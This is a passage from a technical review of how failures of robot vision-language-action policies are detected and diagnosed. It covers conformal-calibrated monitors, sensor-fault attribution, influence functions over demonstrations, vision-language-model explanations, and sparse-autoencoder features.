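Drawing a batch of chunks at every step is slow for a large VLA. Seligmann and colleagues avoid it by comparing each new chunk with the unexecuted rest of the previous one. They divide the disagreement by the arm's speed, because a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement. They also measure how far the last-layer activations $f$ lie from those on the training data, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

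$$(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

This distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data varied little. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either measure is high. The chunk comparison is good at detecting jerky movements, while the distance is good at detecting when a robot keeps repeating a failed grasp. Computing both adds about 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 takes to produce a chunk.

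Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This score has a maximum of 1 and is higher when a monitor catches more failures with fewer false alarms. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5 and from 0.86 to 1.00 with X-VLA. They measured delay as the share of the run that passes before the alarm, averaged over different levels of precision, with a missed failure counted as a full run. The delay ranged from 0.10 to 0.49 with π0.5 and from 0.08 to 0.28 with X-VLA. VLA-FAIL can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's activations and movements may both look normal.

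### From a score to an alarm

All these monitors need a threshold, which their developers set with a method called conformal calibration. Suppose a developer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs. The largest of these peaks is 6.8, so the developer sets the threshold there. If the robot then completes another successful run under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20, or 5 per cent, chance of going above 6.8 and causing a false alarm.

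In general, with $M$ successful runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest peak, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

For 19 runs and a tolerated rate of 10 per cent, $k$ is 18, so the developer uses the second-highest peak. For ten runs and a tolerated rate of 5 per cent, $k$ is 11, but there are only ten peaks. With ten runs, the lowest rate the developer can guarantee is 1 in 11, about 9 per cent. Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues both calibrated their real-robot monitors on ten runs.

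Scores often rise and fall in a regular way during a task, so SAFE and one version of FIPER use a threshold that changes over time. At each moment, the threshold equals the average score of successful runs plus a margin. They set the margin so that, with probability $1-\delta$, a new successful run's score stays below the threshold for the whole run.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A developer could use the same method to calibrate a monitor that outputs random numbers, and that monitor would catch about one failure in twenty.

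It also depends on the new run being like the old ones, an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability. If a new lamp adds 1.0 to every score, each successful run that would have peaked above 5.8 now sets off the alarm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a SAFE-style monitor for OpenVLA-OFT to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but the rate was 26.5 per cent on tasks the monitor had not seen.

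Developers can include some of the expected changes in the calibration. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, trained and calibrated SAFE on extra runs with clutter and reworded instructions. They then tested it on a real arm controlled by π0, with new objects, different lighting and other changes. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. However, an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. Rajaprakash and colleagues also note that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

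### Early alarms and false alarms

Römer and colleagues tried several ways of combining and calibrating FIPER's two scores. The table gives averages over five tasks: three in simulation (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two with real robots (folding a rope and pushing a chair). Each task had its own small policy. Alarm times are given as a share of the task's time limit.

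| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Varies over time, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Varies over time, conformal | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score is high | Constant, conformal | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Varies over time, no guarantee | 100% | 95% | 2% |

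FIPER's main reported result comes from the method in the top row, which has no guarantee and stops about a third of successful runs. Even with conformal thresholds and both scores, the share of successful runs stopped was above the 1 to 10 per cent that Römer and colleagues had set, probably in part because the tests included altered objects and positions.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much time each one wastes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the limit for a robot that stops, resets and starts again after each alarm, assuming that a typical successful run takes a tenth as long as a reset. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, about 137 of every 1,000 runs failed, and each failure wasted as much time as 0.23 resets. A monitor that stopped all of these runs at the first step would save the time of about 31 resets. Each false alarm wastes the time of about 1.24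 resets, because the robot has to reset and repeat the task, so false alarms in 25 runs, or 2.9 per cent of the successful ones, would cancel the saving. Across the two policies they tested, the limit for such a monitor was between 2.0 and 3.3 per cent.

None of the real monitors reliably saved anything under these conditions, but these calculations leave out damage. Many more false alarms can be justified when a robot might drop a glass or hit someone, and Römer and colleagues suggest raising the alarm based on either score alone then.

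Many alarms also come too late for the policy to rescue the run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulator to saved moments in 66 failed runs and let the policy continue from each one many times. Only 14 of the failures contained any moment from which the policy would probably succeed at least half the time, and the last such moment typically came around step 44 of 220. A simple monitor that detects lack of movement raised the alarm at step 133 on average. A recovery movement after the alarm can save some runs that the policy alone can't. To gain time, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed movement before the robot makes it.

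A failure detector can score well in tests even if its alarms come late. Successful runs end when the task is done, while failed runs often continue to the time limit, so run length alone can separate the two. In the data of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, a monitor that only counted steps reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000. Scores that accumulate over the run, such as Sentinel's and the simpler SAFE score, may benefit from the same effect. Römer and colleagues found that summing scores over the whole run improved accuracy mainly because failed runs were longer, and that it delayed the alarm.

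### What the alarm leaves out

Ahmed and colleagues point out that most failure detectors reduce what they measure to a single number. When a gripper closes short of a black bowl, that number may be the same whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. Their method, MIND, adds an explanation to the alarm.

Even identifying the general type of failure is hard. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a monitor that picks the type from a fixed list. The best version was right 39 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of task and 26 per cent on new ones, where guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time. On new real-robot tasks, versions of the monitor scored between 13 and 22 per cent, against 20 per cent for guessing. An alarm may stop the robot before it does any damage,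 but the developer still has to find out what to repair.

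## Can a failure be traced to a sensor or to the training data?

A developer can test for two possible causes of a failure without examining the network's internals. The policy may be responding properly to a faulty sensor, or it may have learned a bad behavior from its demonstrations. The developer can also show a recording of the failure to a vision-language model and ask for the cause. This takes the least work, but the answers are often wrong.

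### A readable stand-in for the policy

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, with a frozen walking policy (its weights no longer change). In one test, they added a constant error of 0.3 radians per second to the gyroscope's reading of how fast the robot was turning. The robot then failed to walk properly in all 16 attempts.

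Looking for unusual readings is a poor way to find such a fault. A robot that stumbles because of its gyroscope will also have strange joint angles and foot contacts, and a healthy robot has strange readings when someone pushes it. Ziegler and colleagues looked instead for the reading that best accounted for the policy's unusual movements. To do this without access to the policy's weights, they fitted a simple equation to its inputs and outputs. For joint $j$ at time $t$, it predicts the target position

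$$u_{t,j} = g_j(\varphi_t, v) + \mathrm{clip}\Big(b_j(\varphi_t, v) + \sum_i c_{i,t,j}\Big)$$

The gait term $g_j$ is the joint's regular movement at point $\varphi_t$ in the step cycle and walking speed $v$. The rest is a correction, which "clip" keeps between −0.15 and 0.15. The correction consists of a baseline $b_j$ and a contribution $c_{i,t,j}$ from each of 57 inputs. Each contribution is the input's reading times a multiplier that depends on the speed and the point in the cycle. The equation is used only for diagnosis, and the frozen policy still controls every movement.

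Because the contributions simply add up, a program can compare each one with its usual value:

1. It divides the step cycle into 20 parts. For each part, it records the average correction to every joint in healthy runs, how much the correction varies, and the average contribution of every input.
2. In a faulty run, it flags a joint whenever the correction $r_{t,j}$ is more than two standard deviations from the healthy average $\bar r_j$ for that part of the cycle.
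3. For each sensor $U$, it adds up how far the sensor's contributions pushed the flagged corrections in the abnormal direction:

$$S_U = \sum_{\text{flagged } (t,j)} \; \sum_{i \in U} (c_{i,t,j} - \bar c_{i,j})\,\mathrm{sgn}(r_{t,j} - \bar r_j)$$

Suppose the correction to one joint is normally 0.02 and is now 0.08. The gyroscope contributes 0.05 more than usual, a thigh sensor 0.02 more and the gravity reading 0.01 less. These differences add up to the excess of 0.06, and each is added to its sensor's score. After many such flags, the sensor with the highest score is the suspect.

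The program then corrects the suspect sensor's reading before it reaches the policy. If the reading normally rises and falls with each step, the program replaces it with the average healthy reading for that point in the cycle. If the reading is normally steady, the program estimates the constant error and subtracts it. In one example, a rear thigh sensor read 0.3 radians too high, which made the robot drift sideways, and it walked properly in only 3 of 16 runs. With the correction, it walked properly in all 16.

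Ziegler and colleagues tried to identify 37 simulated faults, including offsets, stuck readings and dropouts. They tested repairs for 20 of these in 640 runs, half of which included a hard push.

| How the program chose the sensor to repair | Faults identified (of 37) | Runs with proper walking (of 640) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Readable equation | 27 | 429 |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 277 |
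| Most unusual reading | 8 | 248 |
| Sensitivity of the policy's output to each reading (needs its weights) | 33 | 408 |
| Told the right answer | 37 | 451 |

With the readable equation, the robot walked properly in nearly as many runs as when the program was given the identity of the faulty sensor in advance. Boosted trees, a standard prediction method that adds up many small decision trees, predicted the policy's movements on healthy runs as well as the equation did ($R^2$ of 0.9764 against 0.9766, where 1 is perfect). But they identified only 5 of the 37 faults, and repairs based on them made no clear difference.

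One plausible reason is that many readings rise and fall together in healthy walking. A model can then predict a movement from one reading when the policy depends on another, and nobody will notice until a sensor breaks. Ziegler and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this one comparison, because each model flagged its own set of abnormal corrections and the tests reused faults. A different tree model did improve walking on two other robots, though less than the equation did. A developer can't assume that an accurate copy of a policy will explain its failures well, and has to test it on known faults.

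Before the runs in the table, the program had diagnosed the fault from 16 recordings. When the program had to notice and repair the fault during the run, the robot walked properly in 382 of 640 runs. The program made no unnecessary repairs in 64 runs without a fault.

The choice of faults favours the method somewhat, because Ziegler and colleagues picked ten of the 37 based on its early results. Repair raised the share of runs with proper walking from 32 to 76 per cent on nine of these ten, but only from 47 to 60 per cent on the other eleven faults with repair tests. All the evidence comes from simulations with one fault at a time. The method also needs a regular step cycle to define what is normal at each moment, and an arm reaching for a bowl has no such cycle. They haven't yet tried the method on arms or on VLAs.

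### Which demonstrations caused the failure?

If the sensors are working, the policy may have learned its mistake from the demonstrations. The direct way to check a demonstration is to retrain the policy without it and see whether the robot does better. Checking 120 demonstrations this way would take 120 training runs, each followed by a round of tests. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

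Training finds the weights $\theta_0$ that minimise the average loss $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i, \theta)$ over $n$ examples. At the minimum, the slope $\nabla L(\theta_0)$ is zero. We then give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$.

1. The new best weights $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfy $\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
2. For a small $\epsilon$ the weights barely move, so $\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon)$ is approximately $H(\theta_\epsilon - \theta_0)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
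3. Solving for the change in the weights gives $\theta_\epsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_0)$.
4. Any quantity $f$ that depends on the weights therefore changes by about $\epsilon\,\Psi$, where

$$\Psi = -\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_0)$$

$\Psi$ is the influence of $z$ on $f$. Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, which changes $f$ by about $-\Psi/n$.

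Suppose a policy has a single weight $\theta$, the distance from an object at which the gripper closes. In five demonstrations the gripper closes at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 cm. With the loss $\frac12(\theta - z)^2$, training settles on the average, 2 cm. Here $H = 1$, and the slope of the loss on the 6 cm demonstration is $2 - 6 = -4$, so that demonstration's influence on $\theta$ itself is 4. The formula predicts that removing it will change $\theta$ by $-4/5$, or −0.8 cm. The true change is −1 cm, since the other four average 1 cm. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and in this example it would improve with more demonstrations.

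For a robot, the quantity of interest is task success, which depends on physics as well as on the weights. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, handled this with a standard result from reinforcement learning. Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if a rollout $\tau$ succeeds and −1 if it fails, and let $G$ be its average over many rollouts. The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's probability for each movement and the probability of each physical outcome. The physical outcomes, given the movements, don't depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient of the logarithm:

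$$\nabla G = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{(o',a') \in \tau} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid o')\Big]$$

Putting $G$ in place of $f$ gives the influence of a whole demonstration $\xi$ with $T$ steps:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(o',a') \in \tau} \; \sum_{(o,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\Big], \qquad \Psi_a = -\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid o')^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(o,a)$$

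$\Psi_a$ estimates how much one demonstrated movement $a$ raised the probability of one movement $a'$ in the rollout. These effects count in the demonstration's favour if the rollout succeeded and against it if the rollout failed. A developer can run the robot a few dozen times, score every demonstration, remove those with the lowest scores and train again.

Agia and colleagues tried this on a real arm, with 25 rollouts per task. In one task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The person slid the bin in 80 demonstrations, and in another 40 first picked it up and moved it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but did not show on camera. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After the researchers used CUPID to choose the training data, success rose to between 84 and 88 per cent. CUPID did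 not need a successful rollout, because it could count the failures against the sliding demonstrations.

In another task, the background misled the policy much as the brake light misled the driving network. The arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if it stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top. Of the 80 demonstrations with a white background, 60 showed a horizontal pull, while all 40 with a dark background showed a vertical one. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts. When the researchers used CUPID's scores to remove half the demonstrations and retrained the policy, success rose to 84 per cent.

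A rival method, which trains a classifier to tell successful situations from failed ones, appeared to mistake the stacked book for the cause of the failures. The failures did involve a stacked book, but removing demonstrations with stacked books would make the policy's habit worse. Filtering demonstrations by how smooth and predictable they were made almost no difference. These comparisons are good evidence that CUPID found the cause, and that the improvement didn't come just from training on less data.

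Agia's dissertation describes this tracing of failures to demonstrations as a form of diagnosis. The method gives the developer a ranking of demonstrations, but someone still has to watch the lowest-ranked ones and notice that they combine a white background with a horizontal pull. A low rank also doesn't always mean that a demonstration is harmful. In one simulated task, removing almost any of the demonstrations made the policy worse. CUPID does not determine how many to remove.

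### Assumptions and cost

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. *TUCO* (2026), which uses influence functions to choose simulated demonstrations, also states that the loss must have continuous second derivatives and an invertible Hessian. Large networks don't strictly meet these conditions, so CUPID relies on approximations. It compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers and replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix. Because $\log \pi_\theta$ is hard to compute for diffusion policies, CUPID also needs a substitute for it. Agia and colleagues got better results with the size of the network's noise prediction than with the training loss, which was the natural choice and had a more obvious justification. With the training loss, the demonstrated movements that scored as most influential rarely resembled the robot's own.

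CUPID also treats the effect of removing a group of demonstrations as the sum of their separate effects, which can be inaccurate when many of them show the same thing. Its ranking took 25 to 50 rollouts to stabilize on two simpler simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one with two arms.

Scoring all the demonstrations takes about as much computing as training the policy. That is manageable for the small policies in the CUPID experiments, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *ATHENA* that the same kind of calculation for a version of π0 trained on 50 tasks would take about 8,055 GPU-hours, or eleven months on one GPU. They reduced this to 25.7 hours. The gradient for a layer is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, so ATHENA compresses the lists before multiplying them, then keeps only the main directions in which the gradients vary.

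On six real tasks, a policy trained on the two thirds of the demonstrations that ATHENA ranked highest succeeded in 68 per cent of trials. A policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded in 60 per cent, and one trained on a random two thirds succeeded in 50 per cent. Each policy had 150 trials, so the gain over using all the data was 12 extra successes, some of which could be luck. Xu and colleagues scored only the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, so their method would not find a mistake that came from the much larger collection used in pretraining.

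### Asking a vision-language model

A plain-language explanation would be more convenient than a ranking of demonstrations. Two early systems produced such explanations. REFLECT (2023) summarised a robot's experience from images and other sensor data, then used the summary to explain the failure. AHA (2024), a vision-language model, wrote an explanation from a series of images. Its developers trained it on failures they made by altering successful demonstrations.

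*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version. A program picks out the moments when the robot interacts with an object and arranges timestamped images from two cameras in order. A vision-language model searches them for the earliest visible mistake. It then fills in a record with the time, the objects involved, the failed step, the conditions that seem relevant, the images that support the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it.

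Such an explanation is useful only if the model can at least tell whether the robot failed. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. Models did well when success depended on whether an object had visibly moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated.

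Specialised training often made a model worse outside its own benchmark. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained ViFailback-8B on their own recordings of real robots. On their benchmark it detected failure with 98.2 per cent accuracy and picked the right type of failure 90.8 per cent of the time. On FailBench its balanced accuracy was 0.59, and Navasardyan and colleagues found that it answered "failure" almost regardless of what the video showed. This bias barely lowers accuracy on recordings like those of Zeng and colleagues, about 87 per cent of which are failures.

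Naming the cause of a failure is harder than detecting it. Zeng and colleagues asked models to choose between a planning error, a badly positioned gripper, a gripper that had not opened or closed properly, and human interference. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both detected failures with about 93 per cent accuracy but chose the right type only about 41 per cent of the time. The best model without special training reached 68 per cent. When models explained the reason in their own words, an evaluator based on GPT-4o scored the best model without special training at 60.5 per cent and ViFailback-8B at 84.0 per cent. In *LabRobFail (2026)*, a test with chemistry-laboratory robots, GPT-5.4 classified 38.5 per cent of failures correctly and found the right moment in 15.9 per cent.

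Models diagnose failures better when they get more than a long video. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) tested flying and wheeled robots that encountered disturbances. Asking a model about possible hazards every four seconds produced 30 to 40 candidates in a 40-second run, only one of which was the real cause. When the system first isolated the moment of the disturbance and asked only about that, 82.9 per cent of the causes Gemini 2.5 Flash named were correct. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) gave a language model the internal records of a modular robot. The model then correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79 per cent of the errors in the robot's symbolic record of the situation. It was considerably less accurate with images alone. An end-to-end policy keeps no such records, so its developer can't give them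 to a model.

### When the recording does not contain the cause

In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated two robot arms opening a locked door so that they could check explanations of each failure against its known cause. One arm turns a key that springs back when released, and the other pushes the door. The door opens only if the push exceeds a hidden threshold while the first arm holds the key turned. They introduced faults such as a delayed arm or a weak push, and read the cause of each failure from the simulator.

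Researchers showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 8B two images and asked, in three different wordings, whether the hand with the key had acted too late. The AUROC was 0.98 with one wording and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with another. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.99, so the activations contained the information, but the model's answers often did not reflect it. When the researchers showed the model a successful attempt beforehand, the median score rose from 0.50 to 0.97. A developer who did not already know the causes of some failures could not have told which wording to trust.

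Some causes are much easier to identify with sensors other than cameras. A classifier using torque at the arm's wrist scored 0.97 at distinguishing a key that slipped out of the lock from a push that was too weak. With front-camera images the score was 0.77, and the vision-language model's answers were no better than guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues note that several of their sources include force or sound recordings that the models they tested never received.

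In 119 of Bonin and colleagues' 758 attempts, the hands acted at different times and the push was also too weak. If the key hand is late, the push ends before the key turns. The arm pushes equally hard in every such attempt on a given door, and the recording doesn't show how much force the lock needed, so no model could tell from it whether the push would have been enough.

The robot can still recover from such failures by trying corrections in a sensible order. Bonin and colleagues replayed 386 attempts in which the door had stayed shut because the timing, the force or both were wrong. A program that assumed a single cause and tried one correction at a time opened the door in 211 cases within two tries. Another program checked only whether the hands had acted together. It corrected the timing if they had not and the force if they had, then corrected both if the door stayed shut. It opened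 the door in 297 cases, as many as a program that knew the true cause. The program that knew the cause was faster, opening the door on the first try in 289 cases, compared with 200 for the program that checked only the hands.

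## What does the network's internal activity say about a failure?

A recording of a failed run leaves out the policy's intermediate computations. Anyone with the weights can save these too, as activations, the numbers each layer produces at every step. Activations are hard to interpret, but they should differ between a policy that located a bowl correctly but closed the gripper too early and one that misjudged where the bowl was.

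### Why single activations are hard to read

OpenVLA's language model has 4,096 numbers per layer for every token, where a token is an image patch, a word or one part of a movement. Ahmed and colleagues looked for single numbers that reliably tracked one fact about the gripper, the arm or an object, and found none. Such a number might, for example, rise whenever the gripper is about to close.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network keeps track of more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each quantity gets a direction, which is a pattern spread over many numbers. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the policy uses them for three facts:

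- the gripper is about to close: (1, 0)
- the bowl is in the gripper: (−0.5, 0.87)
- the arm is moving down: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first number is −0.5, the bowl may be in the gripper or the arm may be moving down. The two numbers together show which, if only one of the three facts is true. If all three are true, their patterns add up to zero and the layer shows no sign of any of them. A layer can therefore use the same numbers to represent many quantities only if few of them are active at a time.

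### Linear probes

A developer who knows what to look for can use a linear probe. The developer saves the activations $h$ from many frames, labels each frame by whether the gripper closed next, and fits

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$, which $\sigma$ keeps between 0 and 1, is high in the frames where the gripper closed. The direction for that fact is then $w$. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, study how well such linear rules identify the features that matter for a robot's movements, with the aim of controlling those features.

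Probes often work very well. On a real arm running π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues' probes reached a median AUROC of 0.998 on one task and 0.992 on another, so a frame in which the probed fact was true nearly always scored higher than one in which it was false.

But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activity. Ahmed and colleagues also tried probes on an untrained copy of π0.5. The probes still reached 0.87 in its backbone, because the camera image and joint readings enter the network whether or not it has learned anything. They fell to 0.51 in its action expert.

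A trained policy can also carry information without acting on it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared five VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Their probes of the models' internal activity identified the kind of instruction each model had received (correct, empty, negated and so on) with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

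Each probe also needs labels, so a developer finds only what someone thought to look for. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) gives a related reason for not relying on probes. It compares several kinds of robot policy, and the comparison needed a common set of features for all the models, which probes alone do not supply.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

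$$\alpha = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature is on. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature can be completely off. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. In the two-number layer, the autoencoder could rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) from "bowl in the gripper" alone at strength 1. It could also use that feature at strength 2 and the other two at strength 1, because the three features cancel out at equal strength. The second option has a penalty of 4 instead of 1, so training favours the first.

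For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features, four times the number of dimensions in the layer. On one group of LIBERO tasks, about 50 features were active at each token. The reconstruction did not capture 19.5 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the features left out some of what the policy computed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that keeps the 100 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. No theorem guarantees that a feature found either way matches a single human concept. Swann and colleagues therefore test a feature's meaning by looking at the moments when it is strongest and by changing it while the policy runs.

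### Names that have to survive new runs

In most work of this kind, a person looks at those moments and writes down what they have in common. MIND replaces the person with a fixed rule. Ahmed and colleagues first list the allowed concepts. Some describe a state, such as "the bowl is grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "the gripper closes next". The simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true in it.

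Suppose a feature switches on at 200 tokens, and the gripper closes next at 190 of them. The feature's precision for the concept "gripper closes next" is 190/200, or 95 per cent. If the gripper closes next at 1,000 tokens altogether, the feature's recall is 190/1,000, or 19 per cent. MIND assigns a concept to a feature only if precision is at least 90 per cent, recall is at least 5 per cent and the feature switches on at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature gets the one with the highest recall.

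The name must then pass the same test on runs that were not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues chose names on nine tasks from twelve starting arrangements, then tested them on eight new arrangements and a tenth task. A feature's firings had to come from at least five runs, with no run supplying more than half. Some names for states and some for decisions passed. No names passed when the team applied the same rule to raw activations, random directions and an untrained copy of OpenVLA. In π0.5's simulated tasks, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw activations.

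Naming a feature precisely establishes only that the feature and a fact occur together. To test whether the policy acts on a decision feature, Ahmed and colleagues clamped it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the simulated robot worked. In OpenVLA, this succeeded for 12 of 14 movement concepts, raising the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent. Clamping other features equally strongly, or pushing in a random direction, raised the share by at most 8 percentage points.

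In π0.5, clamping a feature moved the arm along the correct axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of +x steps from 36 to 6 per cent, whereas clamping random features gave 48 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues don't consider the name a mistake, because probes trained with labels also pointed the wrong way. They attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. The name may still be good enough for interpreting a failure, but a developer who used it to move the arm forwards would move it backwards. Swann and colleagues also found that many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable effect when changed.

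### Which fault made the gripper close early?

MIND's alarm works on a short history of the named features. For each feature it records whether the feature is on now, how often it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. If $z_t$ is the list of all these numbers at step $t$, the alarm score is

$$s_t = w^\top z_t + w_0$$

where training sets the weights $w$ to separate failing frames from successful ones. Because the score is a plain weighted sum, it splits exactly into parts:

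$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

Here $\bar{z}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages over successful runs. Suppose the concept "gripper closes next" has a weight of 3 and was on in 12 of the last 16 frames, against an average of 2. It then adds 3 × (0.75 − 0.125), or about 1.9, to the score. Adding up the parts for each concept and ranking the totals shows which concepts set off the alarm.

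In the earlier example, the arm closes its gripper a few centimetres short of the black bowl. If the policy has misjudged the bowl's position, the feature for "gripper near the bowl" should be on when the gripper starts to close. If that feature stays off while "gripper closes next" comes on, MIND reports an early decision to close.

This reasoning depends on a feature being inactive, which is weaker evidence than a feature being active. A feature can be named for a concept even if it is inactive up to 95 per cent of the time that concept is true, so "near the bowl" could be off even though the policy had registered the bowl. The naming rule also selects features that agree with the simulator. It might therefore reject a feature that tracked the policy's mistaken estimate of where the bowl was, because that feature would be active when the gripper was not near the bowl. The clamping tests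 covered movements of the arm, so they don't show that OpenVLA uses these particular features when it closes the gripper.

Real alarms are less clear-cut than the example. In one failed OpenVLA run with the black bowl, the alarm came at step 66, 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper supplied 30 per cent of the evidence and a forward movement 13 per cent. The largest part, 32 per cent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, from which a developer can tell that something is unusual but not what. No feature for a grasped bowl became active. A language model summarised the record in a short note, writing that the policy "decided to close the gripper five times" without a lasting grasp.

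### How good are the alarms and the diagnoses?

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that reads the full activations and may detect failures but can't name anything. In simulation, they moved and turned the objects to make π0.5 fail more often, then tested both monitors on 77 failed and 88 successful runs. MIND's AUROC was 0.991 and the other monitor's was 0.988. This means that, of the 6,776 pairs of one failed and one successful run, MIND gave the successful run the higher failure score in about 61, and the other monitor did so in about 81.

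| Policy and task | MIND's named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (0.980–1.000) | 0.988 (0.973–0.999) |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, pressing a bell | 0.72 (0.63–0.81) | 0.63 (0.48–0.77) |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, lifting a pot | 0.58 (0.50–0.65) | 0.60 (0.52–0.67) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) | 0.74 (0.45–0.93) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) | 0.61 (0.32–0.85) |

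The brackets give 95 per cent intervals, which overlap in every row, so the named features detected failures about as well as the full activations did. That is a respectable result, since MIND discards any activity that has no named feature. At the chosen thresholds on π0.5's simulated tasks, MIND caught 99 per cent of failures with 3 per cent false alarms, while the full activations caught 95 per cent with 6 per cent false alarms. MIND typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the full activations.

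A rule based only on run length would have raised the alarm 158 steps after the failure began, so MIND uses more than run length. For LingBot-VLA, another model with an action expert, Ahmed and colleagues removed the effect of run length by scoring only the opening frames. The results were much lower, partly because most of the pot failures happened after those frames.

On the real robot, all four intervals include 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing. The operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14 per cent of its frames showed the failure, compared with about 65 per cent for OpenVLA. The number of runs seems to matter less. When Ahmed and colleagues cut OpenVLA's data to the size of the robot's dataset, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. Another version of MIND, which averaged three scores, reached 0.84 on the stove task and detected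 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

The diagnoses were much less accurate than the alarms raised in simulation. MIND's note gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and a third of π0.5 failures in simulation. It was right for 3 of the 8 stove-task failures that could be scored and 4 of the 10 failures with the cups. It also described at least 6 of the 8 successful cup runs as failures.

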